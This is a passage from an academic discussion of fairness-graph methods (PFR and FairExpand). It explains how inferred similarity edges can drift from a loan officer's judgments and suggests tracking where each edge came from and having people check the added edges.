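The likely edges carry a different risk, because the program may add ones the loan officer would reject. Suppose she has answered only one question so far, saying that A and B deserve similar treatment. Both have long records, and their credit scores are 20 points apart. The program may well infer that close scores make people alike. It would then add an edge between C and D, which she would reject, and omit the edge between B and D, which she would draw. The next round of training would treat C and D alike, and the program would count the result as further evidence for its rule. The finished graph might contain three edges, only one of which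 the officer drew, with nothing to distinguish hers from the others.

The nearest-neighbour graph in PFR has the same weakness, since it also pulls C and D together. But PFR keeps the two graphs separate, and γ shows how much weight each one gets. FairExpand merges the edges it infers with the respondents' judgments, so a researcher who uses it on real answers should record where each edge came from, give the added edges less weight, and exclude any that a respondent has rejected.

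The person building the graph could also ask a respondent to judge the edges a program would add. FairExpand added only 150 edges to the Coauthor graph, and at 21 seconds each, a respondent could check them all in under an hour. Salganik and colleagues suggest that future programs could use active learning to select the edges they add. If the program sent the selected pairs to a respondent instead, every new edge would reflect a person's judgment.
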